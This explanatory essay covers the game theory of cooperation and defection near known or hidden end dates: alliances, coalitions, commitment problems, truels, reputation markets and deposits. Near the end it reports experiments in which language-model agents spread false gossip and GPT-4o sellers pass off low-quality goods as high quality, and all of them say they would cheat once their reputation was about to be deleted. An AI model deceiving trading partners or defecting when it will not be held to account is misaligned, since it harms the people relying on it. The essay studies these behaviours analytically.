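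Players who care only about money should never choose to fight, since an equal split brings 225 tokens and a fight is worth 112.5. This differs from the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting earns more whatever the partner does.

The researchers changed one feature at a time. In one version, the peaceful split gave 70% to one ally and 30% to the other, and the computer randomly assigned the shares only after the victory. Even the smaller share was worth 135 tokens, more than a fight was worth. In two other versions, the split was equal, but each ally had to declare before the war whether it intended to split or fight. Allies told only the experimenters in one of these versions and told the other players in the other, and they could ignore their declarations without penalty. The table gives the results from the 2013 working paper by Ke and colleagues.

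| Version | Allies who chose to fight | Winning alliances that fought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | 13.6% | 24.0% |
| Unequal shares | 32.6% | 54.5% |
| Equal shares, private declaration | 16.8% | 27.5% |
| Equal shares, public declaration | 14.4% | 25.4% |

Unequal shares more than doubled the number of fights between allies. Allies due to receive 30% were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose to fight than allies with equal shares, and those due to receive 70% were 11 points less likely.

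Former allies who fought each other spent an average of 165 tokens each. With an even chance at the 450-token prize, a fighter could therefore expect to end up with only about 225 − 165 = 60 tokens, less than half of the 135 that the disadvantaged ally would have received in an unequal peace. Ke and colleagues suggest that allies turned down such a peace because people care how they do compared with others. An unequal peace gives one ally 315 tokens and the other 135, whereas both have the same prospects in a fight.

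The allies anticipated this. In the second half of the experiment, each spent an estimated 37 tokens against the outsider when the shares would be unequal, compared with 54 when they would be equal. Before the victory, neither ally knew who would get the larger share, so peace was worth an average of 225 tokens in both versions. The difference in spending is therefore good evidence that expecting a quarrel makes allies contribute less, and it is stronger than the evidence from the first experiment.

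### Promises that bind nobody

The declarations did not significantly change how often allies fought. When the other players could see the declaration, 89% of allies promised to split, compared with 81% when only the experimenters could see it. Some of the extra promises were probably attempts to mislead. Among allies whose final choice contradicted a public declaration, 69% had promised to split and then chose to fight. When the declaration was private, most of those who contradicted it had said they would fight and then chose to split.

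When an ally publicly threatened to fight, its partner spent about 31 tokens less against the outsider. Being honest about a planned defection therefore hurt the alliance, much as A earns less in the ten-day trade if it announces an early date for its defection.

Allies who had privately declared that they would fight their partners spent about 40 tokens more against the outsider than those who intended to share, so hard work was not a sign of loyalty either. They may have hoped to keep the whole prize. Allies who had contributed more than their partners were also more likely to choose a fight, by about 5 percentage points for a gap of 50 tokens. They may have felt that they deserved more than half, or wanted to punish their partners for contributing less.

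In its account, the Max Planck Society advises allies to agree in advance how to divide the spoils, but agreement alone is not enough. In the version with unequal shares, over half of the winning alliances fought even though everyone had known the rule from the start. Allies need a division that both will still accept after they win, or one that neither can undo.

Real alliances may be somewhat sturdier than these, because their members usually choose each other. In *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests*, Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2013) found that allies who had chosen to join forces were less inclined to leave the effort to their partner than allies whom the researchers had forced together. But the people willing to spend the most preferred to compete alone, perhaps because they expected a partner to exploit them.

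### Why three members can be safer than two

In an alliance of two, nobody is left to restrain the stronger member once the enemy is gone, but a third member can change that. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006; revised journal version 2008) studies groups in which no court or constitution can enforce an agreement, such as the leaders of a military coup.

In one model of these alliances, each member has a fixed amount of power. Any members that together hold more than half of the group's power can expel the rest and divide everything among themselves. Those who remain can then do the same to each other. A coalition is self-enforcing if every group strong enough to expel the others would itself face another expulsion afterwards.

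A single member is always safe. When two members have different amounts of power, the stronger has more than half the total and can expel the weaker. If three members have power 3, 4 and 5, the total is 12, so expelling anyone takes more than 6, and no member can do it alone.

| Pair that could expel the third | Combined power | What would happen next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 and 4 | 7 of 12 | 4 would expel 3 |
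| 3 and 5 | 8 of 12 | 5 would expel 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 9 of 12 | 5 would expel 4 |

If any two members joined to expel the third, the stronger of the two would expel the weaker next, so the weaker refuses to take part. All three therefore stay in the alliance without trusting each other or caring about each other's welfare. Each stays loyal to the member it could help expel because that member protects it from the other.

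If a fourth member with power 10 joins, the total rises to 22, and a group needs more than 11 to expel the rest. Member 10 falls just short and would need a partner, but it would expel that partner next. It could also expel two partners, because even the strongest two, 4 and 5, have only 9 between them. So none of the smaller members wants to side with 10. Together, 3, 4 and 5 have 12, which is enough to expel 10. They already know they will be safe with each other afterwards, so they expel 10, even though it is the most powerful member.

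A larger alliance can be less stable than a smaller one. If all members have nearly equal power, an alliance of three is stable, but one of four is not, because three members can expel the fourth and then trust each other. Three members can also expel the rest from an alliance of five, and the strongest three can do so in an alliance of six because they hold slightly more than half the power. In an alliance of seven, expelling anyone takes at least four members and would leave a group of four, five or six. Those groups are all unsafe, so nobody wants to end up in one, and the seven stay together.

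Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that ruling councils of three should be more common than councils of two. The two Roman triumvirates were councils of three, and both ended with their members fighting each other. The first fits the model fairly well, since Crassus's death in 53 BC left Caesar and Pompey as a pair, and they were at war four years later. The second is harder to explain, because Octavian removed Lepidus in 36 BC and later went to war with Antony, so Antony had a reason to protect Lepidus but failed to do so.

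The coalition of 3, 4 and 5 also depends on each member being sure that its partner would betray it. Suppose the members divide their income in proportion to their power. Member 4 gets a third of the total now, but would get four ninths if it helped 5 expel 3 and 5 then let it stay. It should help if it thinks the chance that 5 would let it stay is above three quarters. Doubt about whether a partner is selfish can therefore break up this coalition, whereas in the theory of Kreps and colleagues it helps to preserve cooperation.

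### When power will shift at a known date

The three members are safe only while none of them has more than half of the power. Suppose everyone knows that member 5's power will rise from 5 to 8 next year, which will let it expel both of the others. Members 3 and 4 could prevent this by expelling 5 now, while they hold 7 of the 12 units of power. But 4 would then have more than half of the remaining power and would expel 3. Member 3 would be expelled either way, and sooner if it helped 4, so it refuses. A promise by 4 to keep 3 would save them both if 3 believed it, but 3 has no reason to.

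Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides could gain from an agreement, but one will later have a reason to break it, and nothing will prevent that. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) uses the idea to explain why a state might attack a rival that is growing stronger, even though both would be better off at peace.

In a two-year example, A and B share an income of 100 a year, and either can start a war. The winner takes all the income from then on, and the war costs each side 10. A is in decline, with an 80% chance of winning a war this year but only a 30% chance next year.

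- If A attacks now, it expects 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150.
- If A waits, B could get 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 next year by fighting, so it will leave A at most 40. Even if B gives A the whole 100 this year, A gets no more than 140.

A therefore does better by attacking now, although the war will destroy 20 and leave B with an expected payoff of only 30. If A got 155 over the two years and B got 45, both would be better off than in a war. But B can hand over at most 100 in the first year, so it would still owe A 55 in the second. By then B could get 60 by fighting but only 45 by keeping its word.

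A attacks to avoid the terms it would have to accept once B is stronger. Both sides judge the odds correctly, and A has this reason to attack even if it does not fear an attack from B.

Whether war can be avoided depends on the size of the shift. If A's chance next year were 50%, B could get only 40 by fighting, so it could credibly leave A with 60. A could then get up to 160 by keeping the peace, more than the 150 it expects from war. With these numbers, war is unavoidable only if A's chance will fall below 40%. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several explanations of war that had seemed separate.

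B can therefore prevent the war by limiting its own growth in a way that A can verify. It could also give A something this year that it can't take back later, like a deposit.

Victory itself may bring the shift in power between allies. Suppose A and B are fighting C, and B's army will be much stronger than A's once B no longer has to hold back C. A then has a reason to settle its dispute with B while B is still busy with C, and may even prefer that C survive. This reason to defect goes beyond the one in the contest model, where A only contributes less.

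### How a longer future can make war more likely

In a prisoner's dilemma, a longer expected future makes cooperation easier to sustain. But it can make cooperation harder if one side can eliminate the other for good. Ke and colleagues describe an experiment by McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in which two players were more likely to fight when the future mattered more, because beating the rival once removed the need to fight again.

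Suppose two rivals split an income of 10 a year equally and each spends 2 a year on arms to deter the other, so each keeps 3. If they fight, both lose this year's income and what they have spent on arms. From next year on, the winner receives 10 a year and no longer needs arms, and the loser gets nothing.

Each rival has an even chance of winning. Compared with peace, a fight costs each of them 5 this year and brings an average gain of 2 in every later year, since half of 10 is 5 and peace would have brought 3. If p is the continuation probability, the expected number of later years is p/(1 − p). Fighting pays if

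2p/(1 − p) > 5

which means that p is above 5/7. A player that defects in the prisoner's dilemma still has to face its partner the next day, but the winner of this war never has to face its rival again.

### Three-way duels

Brams and Kilgour (1998), in *Backward induction is not robust*, use three-person duels, called truels, to show how much can depend on how a game ends. In a simple version, three players who never miss act simultaneously in each round. Each can shoot one of the others or fire into the air. A player gets 3 points for surviving alone, 2 for surviving with one other player, 1 if all three survive, and 0 for dying.

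If the players know exactly how many rounds there will be, everyone shoots in the last round, because nobody can shoot back later. If they pick their targets at random, each player has a one in four chance that the other two kill each other and it survives alone. The last round is therefore worth 3/4 of a point to each player on average.

In the round before, a player that shoots while the others hold their fire will have one opponent left. The two will shoot each other in the last round, so the shooter gets nothing. It does better to fire into the air and take its chances in the last round. The same is true in every earlier round, because two survivors always shoot each other at the first opportunity. The truce lasts until the last round, even though every player knows when that will be. As with members 3, 4 and 5, each player holds back because removing one rival would leave it exposed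 to the other.

If the players fire one at a time instead, the number of turns can decide who lives. Suppose A, B and C take turns in that order, skipping anyone who has died. They all fire into the air until the last turn, since anyone who shoots earlier will be the next to die. Whoever has the last turn can shoot safely, and that is A if there are ten turns and B if there are eleven. Brams and Kilgour show that the outcome of a truel can depend on whether the number of rounds is even or odd, which they call the parity problem.

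They call the other difficulty the uncertainty problem, because it arises when the players don't know when the game will end. Go back to the version in which all three act at once, and suppose that after each round there is a 55% chance of another, with no upper limit. If everyone always holds their fire, each gets 1 point. A player that shoots gets 2 points if the game ends at once and nothing if it continues, which averages 0.45 × 2 = 0.9. The truce can therefore last for as long as the game does. (Everyone shooting in the first round is also an equilibrium.)

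Now keep the 55% chance but add a rule that the game stops after twenty rounds at the latest. If they reach round twenty, all three will shoot, so that round is worth 0.75. In round nineteen, holding fire is worth

0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.86

and shooting is worth 0.9, so everyone shoots then too. The calculation is the same for each earlier round, and the players end up shooting in the first. Even if nobody fired, the chance of reaching round twenty would be only about 1 in 86,000, but the limit still ends the truce. If they had known that there would be exactly twenty rounds, they would have held their fire for the first nineteen.

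## Uncertain end dates and reputations that outlast an agent

A random ending removes the last round only if there is no latest possible date. A maximum length can therefore end cooperation in a trade, as the twenty-round limit ended the three-way truce. Suppose A and B's contract has no fixed length, and after each day there is a 90% chance of another, well above the 50% that steady cooperation requires. If the platform hosting the contract lets no contract run past day 100, both agents would defect on that day and, by backward induction, on every day before it.

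The effect of such a limit depends on how likely the agents are to reach it. If both plan to defect on day one hundred, either can gain 2 points by moving its defection to day ninety-nine. But only about one contract in 30,000 lasts that long, so the expected gain on day one is less than a ten-thousandth of a point. Suppose instead that the platform picks a length between one and twenty days, all equally likely. The average is again about ten days, but the chance of another day falls from 95% after day one to 50% after day nineteen and zero after day twenty. One contract in ten reaches day nineteen, so moving a planned defection from day twenty to day nineteen has an expected gain of 0.2 points, which an agent is much more likely to notice. A designer who needs a limit should keep the daily chance of ending constant and set the limit far beyond the usual length.

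### Guessing when a random game will stop

People cooperated more under random endings than under fixed ones in Pedro Dal Bó's experiment, but a random ending encourages cooperation only if the agents believe it is random. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play 24 games each against a computer program that they knew would play grim trigger. On the scale used here, T, R, P and S were 5, 3, 1 and 1/3. The researchers told the players the continuation probability and showed them the program's next move before each choice, so the players had to guess only when the game would stop.

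The best plan is to cooperate throughout if the continuation probability is above one half and to defect throughout if it is below. Switching from cooperation to defection partway through never makes sense, because the chance of another round stays the same. Yet in each of three groups, two of students and one of online workers, 69% to 78% of participants made this switch at least once.

Duffy and colleagues use the term "end-timing" for defecting on a bet that the current round will be the last. One student, in a game with a continuation probability of 0.85, cooperated for five rounds and defected in the sixth, which happened to be the last. Two games later, the student defected in the sixth round again, but that game ran for fifteen rounds. On the scale used here, the student earned 29 points in the longer game and could have earned 45.

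Some of these switches were probably mistakes, since many players also went back to cooperating after defecting, which can't help against grim trigger. But in the first two groups, such mistakes became rarer with practice while end-timing became more common, rising from 10% to 14% of games among students and from 8% to 12% among online workers. This suggests that much of the end-timing was deliberate. The researchers compare it to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that an event becomes more likely the longer it has failed to occur.

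An agent that believes a round is the last has the same reason to defect whether or not the belief is true. If A is convinced that the contract will stop on day six, its best plan against a reciprocator is to defect that day. A software agent that reads the continuation probability in its instructions can avoid mistaking the end date, but one that estimates it from the length of its past contracts might get it wrong.

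### When each agent knows a date but not what the other knows

Hiding the end date from every agent is often impractical, because an agent may know when its budget runs out or when its owner will shut it down. But backward induction works only if the date is common knowledge, and game theorists have known since the 1980s that private information about the length of the game can be enough to restore cooperation.

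In *Cooperation in Repeated Games When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known*, Neyman (1999) proved that an extremely small departure from common knowledge of a game's length is enough to make cooperation possible. The players always know the number of rounds to within a fixed margin, and they know it exactly except with a small probability, ε. They may also know that the other knows, and know that the other knows that they know, for a number of layers equal to ε times the number of rounds. With an ε of 1% and a thousand rounds, the knowledge is ten layers deep, whereas backward induction needs almost a thousand. Any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself can then be approximated in a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

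*Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke, 2012) reports an experiment that created this kind of uncertainty by telling one player the true number of rounds and the other a number five lower, without saying who had which. Suppose A hears ten and B hears fifteen, so the game lasts fifteen rounds. When round eleven begins, A can work out that the game will last fifteen rounds, but B still thinks it might last twenty. A therefore has a reason to keep B cooperating through round fourteen. Cooperating until the second-last round is an equilibrium, but so is constant defection. In the experiment, many players kept cooperating past the number of rounds they had been told.

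In another experiment, Bruttel and co-authors let players choose not to learn the length of a game with a fixed end. Pairs who didn't know the length avoided the usual drop in cooperation near the end. But their cooperation declined faster in the middle of the game, especially if they didn't know that their partner had also chosen not to know. Choosing not to know therefore seems to work better as a commitment when the partner can see that choice.

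### Salmi's private deadlines

In *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, Salmi (2024) gives each player an exit date that the other can't see. The game ends on the earlier of the two dates, so each player knows the game can't continue past their own date.

If each player privately knows its own last day and the two dates are independent, both can reciprocate until their own last day and defect on that day. A player on its second-last day still has a reason to cooperate, because its partner probably has a later date and will cooperate tomorrow if nobody has defected. The player can then exploit that cooperation. In Salmi's game, where helping lowers the helper's payoff by a fixed amount and raises the partner's by more, this works under exactly the same condition as when neither player knows its own date. Private knowledge of the end therefore does not harm cooperation before the last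 day.

The plan fails if the dates are likely to coincide, for example because one event will shut down both agents. If helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the partner 5, the simple plan can't be an equilibrium when the chance of a shared date is at least two thirds. A player on its second-to-last day then expects its partner to defect tomorrow whatever happens, so it defects today.

Salmi proves that cooperation can still survive any correlation short of perfect if the game is likely to be long. Players cooperate for most of the game, then start defecting at random as their own deadlines approach. Continued cooperation is therefore informative, because a partner facing the same deadline might well have defected by now. One that hasn't is more likely to have a later deadline.

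The calculation is short in a variant of the model where both players have the same end date. Suppose the contract ends on day ten. A has learned this and thinks there is a 60% chance that B has too. If B hasn't, it thinks the contract is unlikely to end soon, and it reciprocates. Any agent that knows the date will defect on day ten, so the open question is what it does on day nine. The table shows what A can expect over the last two days.

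| What agents that know the date do on day nine | A cooperates, then defects | A defects on both days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | 5.6 | 6 |
| Always defect | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Cooperate one time in three | 4.4 | 4.4 |

If informed agents always cooperated on day nine, A would do better to defect that day, and if they always defected, A would do better to cooperate, so neither rule can be an equilibrium. When they cooperate one time in three, A does equally well by cooperating or defecting, and is willing to cooperate one time in three as well. If B then cooperates on day nine, A's estimate of the probability that B knows the date falls from 60% to one third.

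On day eight, A expects 3 + 4.4 = 7.4 points from cooperating and 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 from defecting, so it cooperates. It has even more reason to cooperate on every earlier day. A expects 28.4 points in total, although it knows the date and thinks B probably does too. If the date were common knowledge, A would get 10.

The more certain A is that B knows, the earlier the random defection has to begin. At 99% certainty, with these payoffs, it covers about the last ten days. That would be all of a ten-day contract, but in a hundred-day contract the agents could still cooperate for about ninety days.

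This closely resembles the theory of Kreps and colleagues, but with an uninformed partner in place of a committed reciprocator, so nobody has to be irrational or unusually loyal.

### Members who leave at different times

Hidden end dates protect cooperation before an agent's last day but do little about the last day itself. One remedy is to have each agent leave a group that continues without it. Jacques Crémer showed how this can work in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (1986), where members work hard early in their careers because younger colleagues will reward them for it at the end.

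Suppose a group always has three agents, each of which stays for three periods. At the end of every period, the oldest agent leaves and a new one replaces it. Each pair in the group trades once per period, with the usual payoffs. The group's rule is to cooperate with everyone in good standing, except that an agent in its last period may defect. An agent that breaks this rule loses its good standing, and the others defect on it until it leaves.

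| Period of membership | Trade with the two others | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 3 from the second-period agent, 0 from the leaver | 3 |
| Second | 3 from the first-period agent, 0 from the leaver | 3 |
| Third | 5 from each of the others | 10 |

Each agent gets 16 points over its three periods, compared with 6 if everyone always defected. An agent that defects on both others in its second period gets 6 points instead of 3, but then gets only 2 in its last period instead of 10, so it is better off waiting. A newcomer also has a reason to cooperate with a leaver that is about to cheat it. If it refused, it would gain 1 point now but lose the reward when its own turn to leave comes.

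The leaver's defection is part of the arrangement here. Younger members accept the loss and defect in turn when they leave. Each agent therefore gets fewer than the 18 points that three periods of full cooperation would have given it. Michihiro Kandori showed in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (1992) that if members stay and overlap for long enough, almost any outcome that gives every member more than it could guarantee itself can be an equilibrium.

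However, the group itself must have no known end date. If it has one, the last agents to leave have no one to reward them, and cooperation unravels backward from there. Departures also have to be staggered. If a company replaces all its trading agents with a new version on the same night, they all have the same last day. Newcomers must also be able to see how a departing agent behaved before they joined, or they can't tell whether it has earned its reward.

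### Selling a good name

A departing agent also has a reason to cooperate if it can sell its reputation. Suppose A trades under a name with a clean record, and a buyer will pay 4 points for that name but only 1 if the record shows a defection. On day ten, defecting on a cooperating partner would gain A 2 points but lose it 3 on the sale, so A cooperates. This works only if the price difference exceeds the gain from defecting and the buyer can check what A did on day ten before paying.

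Steven Tadelis modelled the trade in firms' names in *What's in a Name? Reputation as a Tradeable Asset* (1999). In this model, customers see a firm's record but not whether its owner has changed. If they could see the sale, they might ignore the previous owner's record, and the name would be worth little. Tadelis studied how this trade affects effort in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (2002), where an owner close to retirement has as much reason to work hard as a young one.

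However, dishonest sellers can also buy good names. If only honest sellers bought them, customers would trust those names completely, which would make them valuable to cheats. Tadelis found that no such equilibrium exists. A market for names can therefore lead A to cooperate on day ten and still let A sell its record to a buyer that will use it to defect on day eleven.

### Gossip among agents that never meet again

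If a trader never meets the same partner twice, only other traders can reward or punish it. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* studies whether language-model agents can do this by talking about each other. In its main game, one agent can give up 1 point so that another gets 5. Each agent then plays the other role with a different partner, and no pair meets twice.

Gossip can't sustain cooperation when the number of rounds is known. The last donor saves a point by refusing, and backward induction extends the refusal to every earlier round. This holds even if everyone sees every action, because the proof doesn't depend on how much the agents know about each other.

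With no last round, the result depends on who learns what. If only the two agents involved see a refusal, no one else can respond to it, and refusing is still the only equilibrium outcome. If the recipient tells everyone, the agents can agree to give only to those whom nobody has reported for refusing. Let g be the discount factor. An agent that gives and stays in good standing expects

−1 + 5g − g² + 5g³ − … = (5g − 1)/(1 − g²)

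and one that refuses expects nothing from then on. Giving is worthwhile if g is at least one fifth. The equilibrium also needs truthful reports, and the argument for those is thin. A recipient's message doesn't affect its own payoff, so it gains nothing by lying, but it gains nothing by telling the truth either.

The researchers tested eight models in groups of nine agents. The prompt described each agent as self-interested, rational and far-sighted, and the game as either lasting exactly 36 rounds or continuing indefinitely. They also stopped the indefinite games after 36 rounds, so only the agents' expectations differed. The table shows how often donors gave, as a percentage.

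| Model | Known end, gossip | Open end, no gossip | Open end, gossip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 98 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 0 | 73 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 0 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0 | 0 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54 | 0 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 8 | 60 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 96 | 36 | 99 |

The first four, which the paper classes as reasoning models, followed the theory closely, giving often only when the game had no known end and others would hear about a refusal. GPT-4o Mini gave almost as often with a known end as without one, so its cooperation is weak evidence about whether the reputation system works. The averages for Qwen3 and Gemini are rough because each comes from five runs that differed widely.

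In a second game, both agents in each pair chose at the same time, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Gossip again raised cooperation in all eight models when the end was open, but by much less in some. Llama 4 Maverick cooperated only 17% of the time and Gemini 23%, while DeepSeek with reasoning on again reached 100%.

The reasoning models refused to give when the end was known, whereas GPT-5 defected only in the last round in the experiments by Pal and colleagues. This may be partly because a partner in those experiments could repay kindness directly. The prompts may also have contributed, since one optional section told agents to use backward induction in games of known length. However, the researchers found that this section was not the main reason for cooperation in the open games.

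Agents sometimes spread false gossip. Gemini praised one donor for cooperating when that donor had refused, and Qwen3 accused another of refusing when it had given. The system usually withstood both these errors and deliberate abuse. Agents gave less and less to a partner that always refused. When the researchers added two agents that always refused, praised each other and slandered everyone else, most models earned more than the two conspirators. Agents can check gossip against their own experience, which limits how far a lie can spread.

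Written gossip also worked better than ratings. When agents could send only a 1 or a 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the researchers told them which number meant good conduct. Even then, several models did worse than with written gossip.

All the agents in these games faced the same horizon, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when one agent is about to leave a community that will continue. Such an agent would have no reason to give on its last turn as donor, since bad gossip could no longer hurt it. To keep it giving, the community would need a final reward like the one in Crémer's model, or a name that the agent could sell.

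### New names, leaked dates and departing sellers

A bad record does not harm an agent that can freely change its name. If traders cooperate with every newcomer, A can defect each day under a new name and collect 5 points every time. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick concluded that a community whose members can freely change names has to treat newcomers worse than established members.

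Suppose newcomers must send real work on their first day and get junk in return. An agent that defects and then starts again under a new name gains 2 points on the day it defects and loses 3 the next day. Defecting this way has no net benefit once the continuation probability reaches two thirds. But every honest newcomer also loses 3 points on its first day. The alternative is to make names hard to replace, for example by tying an agent's name to its owner's legal identity. That matters more for software than for people, because an owner can start another copy of an agent almost immediately.

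Hidden end dates have a similar weakness because they can leak, and the effect depends on who finds out. If only A learns that a randomly ended contract will stop today, A can defect and take 5 points from B, but B had no reason to stop cooperating earlier. If the platform announces the date to both, cooperation can unravel backward from that date. Salmi shows that even a convincing rumour need not end cooperation if the agent that is leaving can't be sure its partner has heard it.

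For this reason, Salmi suggests that organisations facing a restructuring tell each worker privately about their own position and avoid public announcements. Privacy may not be enough if workers can gradually infer each other's dates. As the dates become more certain, the phase of random defection grows longer and can take up most of the game. Private notice also has a drawback that the model leaves out, since a worker who doesn't know that a colleague is leaving can't prepare for it.

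Even a public and lasting record may not restrain a seller that has decided to leave. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2010), Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu found that an eBay seller's weekly sales typically grew by 5% before a first negative rating and shrank by 8% afterwards. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and just before leaving, sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average.

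If sellers cheat once they no longer need their reputation, their ratings should worsen before they leave the market. But bad ratings could also drive honest sellers out of business, or sellers who are losing interest might become careless without meaning to cheat anyone. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know when each seller decided to leave. If the decision came before the bad ratings, the ratings can't have caused it.

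## Deposits, staged exchange and binding commitments

A seller about to leave a market has little to lose from a bad rating, but it can still lose a deposit held by someone else. Deposits can therefore deter defection even when everyone can foresee the last day. Two other designs also work with a known end date. Staged exchange reduces what an agent can gain by leaving, and binding commitments make an agent's last move depend on its partner's.

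### How large a deposit must be

Suppose A and B each hand a deposit, D, to the platform that hosts their ten-day contract. The platform inspects the work on day ten and keeps the deposit of any agent that it catches sending junk. Let q be the chance that it catches a defector. If B cooperates on day ten, A gains T − R = 2 points by defecting and loses qD on average, so A cooperates if

qD > 2

If B defects, A gains only P − S = 1 point by defecting too, so a deposit that meets this condition makes cooperation the better choice whatever B does.

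A platform that catches every defector needs a deposit of just over 2 points. If it catches half of them, the deposit must be over 4, and if it catches one in ten, over 20. A deposit that large is over two thirds of the 30 points that A can earn from the whole contract, and A has to lock it up until the platform has checked the last batch.

Deposits must be larger if the platform sometimes penalises honest work by mistake. If this happens with probability f, the condition becomes (q − f)D > 2, because an honest agent also risks its deposit. For example, if the platform catches 10% of defectors and penalises 5% of honest agents, the deposit must be over 40 points. An honest agent then loses over 2 points on average, which leaves it with less than 1 point from day ten. The two agents would have done better to defect on each other without deposits.

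### Which defections to penalise

If the platform secures cooperation on day ten, it removes the defection that started the unraveling. Whether the agents then also cooperate on the earlier days depends on the rule for forfeiting a deposit.

If the platform inspects only day ten, and sending junk that day carries an expected loss of 3 points, both agents cooperate on day ten whatever happened before. Day ten is then worth a fixed 3 points to each agent, instead of a fixed 1 point without deposits, so neither can use it to reward or punish the other for day nine. Both therefore defect on day nine and, by the same reasoning, on every earlier day. Each ends up with 9 points from the first nine days and 3 from day ten, a total of 12, which is only 2 more than without deposits.

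Now suppose the platform penalises an agent only for sending junk to a partner that sent real work. The payoffs on day ten become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A defects | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria here. The agents can therefore cooperate on day ten if neither has defected before and defect if either has, much like the handover on day eleven described earlier. An agent that defects earlier then loses R − P = 2 points on day ten. On day eight, cooperating brings 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 points and defecting brings 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, so both cooperate. On day nine, cooperating (3 + 3) and defecting (5 + 1) both bring 6.

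The tie arises because the gain from defecting, T − R, happens to equal the threatened loss, R − P. Even a tiny expected penalty on day nine would break it. If T were 6, the threat would be too weak, and inspecting only day ten would not stop cooperation from unraveling over the first nine days. The platform would have to inspect day nine as well.

Who receives a forfeited deposit also matters. If it goes to the victim, and the victim expects 3 points in compensation, cooperating with a defector is worth 3 points and defecting in return only 1. Nobody would then retaliate on day ten, so mutual defection would stop being an equilibrium, and the threat of it could no longer sustain cooperation on earlier days. The platform can give the victim up to 1 point without causing this problem, which may be enough to make reporting worthwhile.

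A platform that can inspect every day does not need the threat of retaliation, as long as each day has its own deposit. A single deposit for the whole contract is riskier. Suppose the deposit is 3 points, the platform catches every agent that sends junk, and an agent forfeits its deposit the first time it does so, for any reason. If A defects from day eight on, B would gain 2 points by retaliating on the last two days but forfeit 3, so B keeps sending real work. A collects 15 points over those three days and loses its deposit, which leaves it with 12, compared with 9 for cooperating. Under the narrower rule, B can retaliate without penalty, and A gets only 5 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 4.

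### Language-model sellers with money at stake

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested deposits in TruthMarketTwin, a simulated online marketplace. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by OpenAI's GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds, and their prompts included the total number of rounds.

A high-quality item cost a seller $4 to make and sold for $8. A low-quality item cost $2 and sold for $3. Sellers could label a low-quality item as high quality and earn $6 on it, $2 more than on a genuine high-quality item. Buyers discovered the quality only after paying. In one version of the market, they could then only give the seller a bad rating. In the other, sellers could attach a deposit of $8 to a high-quality claim, and a buyer who received a fake could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit.

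If buyers challenge a share p of fakes that carry a deposit, a fake earns 6 − 8p dollars on average. Lei and colleagues calculate that a genuine item earns more than a fake once p is above one quarter. That is true for each item, but sellers had a production budget of only $18 a round, and fakes cost less to make. Each dollar spent on production earns $1 if the item is genuine and 3 − 4p dollars if it is fake, so a seller that spends its whole budget earns more by cheating until p reaches one half.

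The table gives the averages over five runs.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fakes sold | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Genuine high-quality items sold | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

With deposits, sales of fakes fell by more than two thirds, and both buyers and sellers were better off. Lei and colleagues also report that quality declined in the late rounds with ratings alone, and that deposits removed this decline. With deposits, sellers offered between 32 and 38 genuine high-quality items in every round. With ratings alone, the number ranged from 13 to 26 and varied widely between runs, so the late decline is less certain than the overall difference. Sellers with ratings alone also discussed deception more often in their written reasoning in the last three rounds, which is consistent with a late decline.

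In every round of the ratings-only market, the researchers also asked each seller what it would do if this were the final round and its reputation were about to be deleted. It could sell low quality for the highest profit or remain honest. Every seller chose low quality every time.

This is weaker evidence of planned defection than it sounds. The question was hypothetical and offered only two answers, one of them described as maximising profit, which was the goal the sellers had been given. Buyers bought everything on offer regardless of ratings, so a seller that cared only about profit would have sold only fakes from the first round. Yet only about 13% of the items the sellers actually sold were fakes. The researchers didn't ask the question in the market with deposits, so the answers can't show whether deposits changed the sellers' intentions.

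The reported profits raise a further question about how the deposits worked. Sellers earned $4 on each genuine high-quality item, $1 on each honest low-quality item and $6 on each fake. In the market with deposits this comes to

364.6 × 4 + 83.0 × 1 + 14.0 × 6 = 1,625.4

which is exactly the reported profit, with nothing subtracted for forfeited deposits. The buyers' gains match in the same way, with nothing added. Unless the published totals leave forfeits out, no buyer ever collected a deposit. Sellers may have sold their fakes without one, which the rules allowed. The option of a deposit then made sellers more honest before anyone had lost any money, but a more calculating seller could have used the same loophole for all its stock.

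The researchers posted alarming news in the sellers' message channel to test whether deposits would still deter sellers from selling fakes. The table shows the number of fakes sold.

| News | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| A loan payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| A price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |

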